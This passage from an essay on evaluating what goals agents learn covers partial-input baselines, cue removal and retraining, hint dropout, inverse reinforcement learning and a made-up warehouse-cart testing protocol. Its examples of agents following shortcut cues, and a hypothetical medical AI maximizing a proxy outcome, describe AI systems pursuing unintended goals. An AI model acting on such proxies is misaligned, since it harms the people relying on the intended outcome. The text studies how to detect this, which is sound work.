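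Researchers have made the same mistake with language models. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time because of regularities in how people had written the examples. A model that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time, but it might still have relied mostly on those regularities.

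To test whether the full model used the context, the researchers chose examples that a simple or partial model had answered correctly. They then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed, but kept the sentence containing the misleading cue. The full model was right in about three quarters of the 600 cases in this conflict test. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the answer changed from "leaves it open" to "supports". The model had therefore learned to use the context, but not reliably.

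A partial-input baseline that fails can be misleading too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined supposedly hard examples that a model could not solve from the second sentence alone. Adding one word from the first sentence made 15% of them solvable. Testing the hint alone can therefore miss a shortcut that combines the hint with something else, such as an arrow that works only when a particular wall is in view.

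### Unfamiliar inputs, spare cues and lost skills

Blanking an input can hurt an agent's performance just because the agent has never seen a blank. This was the difficulty with hiding the Pong opponent, and the effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed.

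The type of network also affects the result of a removal test. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared two designs and found that one changed its answers quickly as more of an image was removed, while the other mostly kept them. The same test could make two models look very different even if both had learned to use the same cues.

A short period of extra training helps to show whether an agent is failing because its input is unfamiliar or because the input lacks information it needs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agent with the dirty lens for a further 166,000 steps, about 0.2% of its original training, and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 91.8%. The dirty images must therefore have contained nearly everything the agent needed. But the extra training also changes the agent, so testers should train a copy.

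The same study shows how a spare cue can hide what an agent depends on. When an agent also had a clean depth sensor, it succeeded 98.9% of the time despite the dirty lens. A tester who altered only the colour image might conclude that the agent did not need vision, when it could still detect the walls with the depth sensor. Testers can avoid this mistake by removing each cue separately and then both together. If performance falls only when both are gone, each can replace the other.

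An agent may also fail because it has lost a skill. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues disabled one of the robot's two turning directions, success fell to 20.6%, although the camera and position sensor still worked. The fault had not changed the agent's goal, but it looks much like a changed goal in a table of success rates. Arghal and colleagues point out that limited ability confounds behavioural measures of goal-directedness in general. Recording where the agent goes when it fails helps, because an agent with a broken motor will get stuck in many places, while one that follows a false hint will tend to arrive where the hint points.

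### Removing the hint and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tested methods for identifying the important parts of an image. Their procedure, *remove and retrain*, replaces the supposedly important pixels in both the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If accuracy falls further than it does when the same number of pixels is removed at random, the method has found useful pixels. They trained five networks for each setting because chance differences between networks can affect the result.

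One objection to removing pixels is that the altered input is unfamiliar to the network, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) traces to two papers from 2017. Retraining deals with this objection but changes what the test can reveal. The new network has never seen the removed pixels, so its accuracy shows how much the remaining pixels can contribute. The original network may have used those pixels quite differently. When several cues carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

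If an agent retrained without the hint succeeds, as in Pong, then the task is possible without the hint, but the original agent may still have depended on it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the hint may have been necessary only for learning the task.

This method also takes a lot of compute when applied to agents. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) uses it on agents that learn from demonstrations and recommends retraining several agents, since an agent's score comes from acting in a changing environment. According to Zhao and colleagues, a good navigation policy typically takes more than a billion frames and six months of GPU time to train. Training five agents with a hint and five without would therefore take about five years of GPU time.

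### Hiding the hint at random during training

An approach that needs fewer resources is *hint dropout*, which blanks the hint in a random share of training episodes. The agent gets used to blanks, so they don't confuse it when a later test removes the hint. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* describes a similar use of random blanking for images. Dropout also rewards the agent for learning to do without the hint. In the corridor, blanking the arrow in half of the episodes would cut the follower's success to 75%.

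But dropout never makes the hint wrong. An agent could learn to follow the arrow when there is one and look for the ball only when the arrow is blank. It would score 100% in training and pass every removal test, then walk to the empty end when the arrow was reversed. To discourage this, designers have to include some wrong hints in training as well as missing ones.

Dropout has other drawbacks. The agent trains partly on harder episodes, so it may need more training overall, and it may learn nothing useful from those episodes if it rarely succeeds in them. The agent can also lose some of the benefit of a good hint if the designers make the hint too unreliable, as Cook and colleagues found with noisy guides. Dropout has to be part of training, so it cannot reveal what an existing agent has learned.

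### When a tester can identify a goal

A theoretical result suggests that a tester with enough freedom could work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and in a single environment it usually has many solutions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* on the way.

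The setup assumes that the tester can build new environments from the same list of possible states and choose where each action leads. It also assumes that the agent gets a fixed reward for being in each state and always behaves optimally. The tester sees what the agent would do in every state, which is more than a few episodes would reveal.

The tester first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, and uses the results to find the best and the worst. For any other state *s*, the agent then chooses between staying in *s* and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The tester adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, at which point

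*R*(*s*) = α*R*<sub>min</sub> + (1 − α)*R*<sub>max</sub>.

If the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, then *s* is worth 0.7. One environment can contain such choices for many states, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments would be enough.

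The method cannot determine the reward's units or zero point, but these don't affect what the agent does. It also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since any behaviour would then be optimal. Real testers can rarely change an environment as freely as the method requires. When they must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining possible rewards. They prove that this approach needs only modestly more tests than the best possible strategy.

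In simulated ten-by-ten grids, the tester could change only the walls. The best method that used a single maze still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 points, when the largest reward was 10. This supports testing an agent in several deliberately chosen environments.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment, because an agent that has learned a shortcut may become confused instead. Arghal and colleagues consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, relaxes the optimality assumption somewhat. Its agents favour better actions but keep some randomness, and a tester can recover the reward up to a constant by observing them in sufficiently different environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017)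 studies how to use several tasks to predict behaviour in new ones, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lets the tester choose the environments.

The tester also needs a list of states that distinguishes the possible goals. In the corridor, the list must have separate entries for "at the end with the ball" and "at the end with the arrow", so the tester still has to think of the arrow as a possible goal.

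### What training behaviour cannot predict

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates when an observer can predict an agent's choice in a conflict without running the test. The paper assumes that the agent acts on an internal model of its world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. The model must correctly predict the results of every decision in the training environment, but it may be wrong about other environments. The observer can see the agent's decisions and the resulting utility, *Y*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

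Suppose that somebody now forces a condition *z* to hold, such as an arrow that points away from the ball. If the agent has no other information about its situation, the observer can rule out decision *b* exactly when some alternative *a* satisfies

P<sub>*a*</sub>(*z*) E<sub>*a*</sub>[*Y* | *z*] > P<sub>*b*</sub>(*z*) E<sub>*b*</sub>[*Y* | *z*] + 1 − P<sub>*b*</sub>(*z*).

Here P<sub>*a*</sub>(*z*) is the probability of *z* in training when the agent chooses *a*, and E<sub>*a*</sub>[*Y* | *z*] is the average utility in those cases. For training situations without *z*, the observer does not know what the agent believes would have happened if *z* had held. The left side is therefore calculated as if *a* would have yielded zero utility in those situations, and the right side as if *b* would have yielded the maximum.

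In the corridor, let *a* be walking to the ball and *b* be following the arrow. If the arrow was wrong in 2% of training episodes, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.98, so the observer cannot rule out that the agent will follow the arrow. The observer could rule this out only if the arrow had been wrong in more than half of the episodes.

This bound is so demanding because it must hold whatever the reason some arrows were wrong. The agent might believe that wrong arrows appear only in episodes that are unusual in some other way, and that a forced change would have a different effect. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the causes can tighten the bound, and so can training in several environments where someone deliberately changed the relevant conditions. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

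A proxy goal makes prediction harder still, because the observer sees a different utility from the one the agent is maximizing. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other has a positive guaranteed advantage over it. When the AI maximizes the measured outcome, the guaranteed advantages are −0.4 and −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either one.

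If it instead maximizes its own notion of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how that notion relates to the measured outcome, both are −1, which gives no information. That relationship is usually what is in doubt for an agent that may be following a hint, so a good record in training is a poor substitute for a conflict test.

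### A protocol for one invented agent

In an invented example, a delivery cart in a simulated warehouse must stop at whichever of four equally distant bays holds a red pallet. Its camera can see all four bays. A radio beacon also sends it a bay number, which is always correct in training, and the cart succeeds 98% of the time. A tester could proceed as follows, with 400 episodes for each condition.

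1. **Write down the rival goals.** The cart may be looking for the pallet or going to the bay named by the beacon. The tester also notices that a lamp was always lit above the occupied bay in training, so the cart may be looking for the lamp. The tester records where the cart stops in every episode, because a success rate alone would not distinguish between these goals.

2. **Train the baselines.** A cart that receives only the beacon succeeds 97% of the time. Five carts that train without the beacon, and with the lamps lit at random, average 95%. The beacon is therefore enough for the task but not necessary. Neither result says which of the two the original cart uses.

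3. **Remove the cues separately and together.** The original cart succeeds 61% of the time with the beacon blank, 98% with the lamps off, and 27% with both changes. Random choice would give 25%. The cart must have been using the lamp as a spare cue, and a tester who had only blanked the beacon might have credited it with some ability to find the pallet.

4. **Randomise the beacon and separate the results.** With the lamps off, the beacon names a random bay. It is right in 100 episodes and wrong in 300. The cart reaches the pallet in 119 of the 400, or 30%, which looks like little more than chance. But it succeeds in 98 of the 100 episodes with a correct beacon. In the other 300, it stops at the beacon's bay 267 times, at the pallet 21 times and elsewhere 12 times. The cart is navigating skilfully to the wrong place. The 7% success rate with a wrong beacon has a margin of error of about three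 percentage points.

5. **Give the cart time to correct itself.** The tester doubles the time limit and lets the cart leave a bay after stopping there. With a wrong beacon, it now finds the pallet in 24 of 300 episodes instead of 21. It is therefore not treating the beacon as a first guess to check on arrival.

6. **Check whether it lacks the skill.** The tester trains a copy of the cart for another 1% of its original training time, with the beacon blank and the lamps off. Success rises from 27% to 90%. A new network reaches only 30% after the same short training, so the original cart already had most of what it needed to recognize the pallet. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of goals.

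7. **Repair the training and repeat the tests.** The designers train five new carts with the lamps lit at random and the beacon blank in half of the episodes. These carts find the pallet 95% of the time with a blank beacon, but only 14% of the time with a wrong one. They have learned to follow the beacon whenever it is on. The designers then train five more carts, with a wrong beacon in another 20% of episodes, and success with a wrong beacon rises to 93%.

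8. **Try a conflict that was not in the training.** The beacon now starts with the right number and switches to a wrong one when the cart is halfway there. The five repaired carts average 68%, and individual carts range from 41% to 88%. Most of the failures end at the bay that the beacon named last. The carts have learned to distrust a beacon that is wrong from the start, but they still often follow one that changes its signal on the way.
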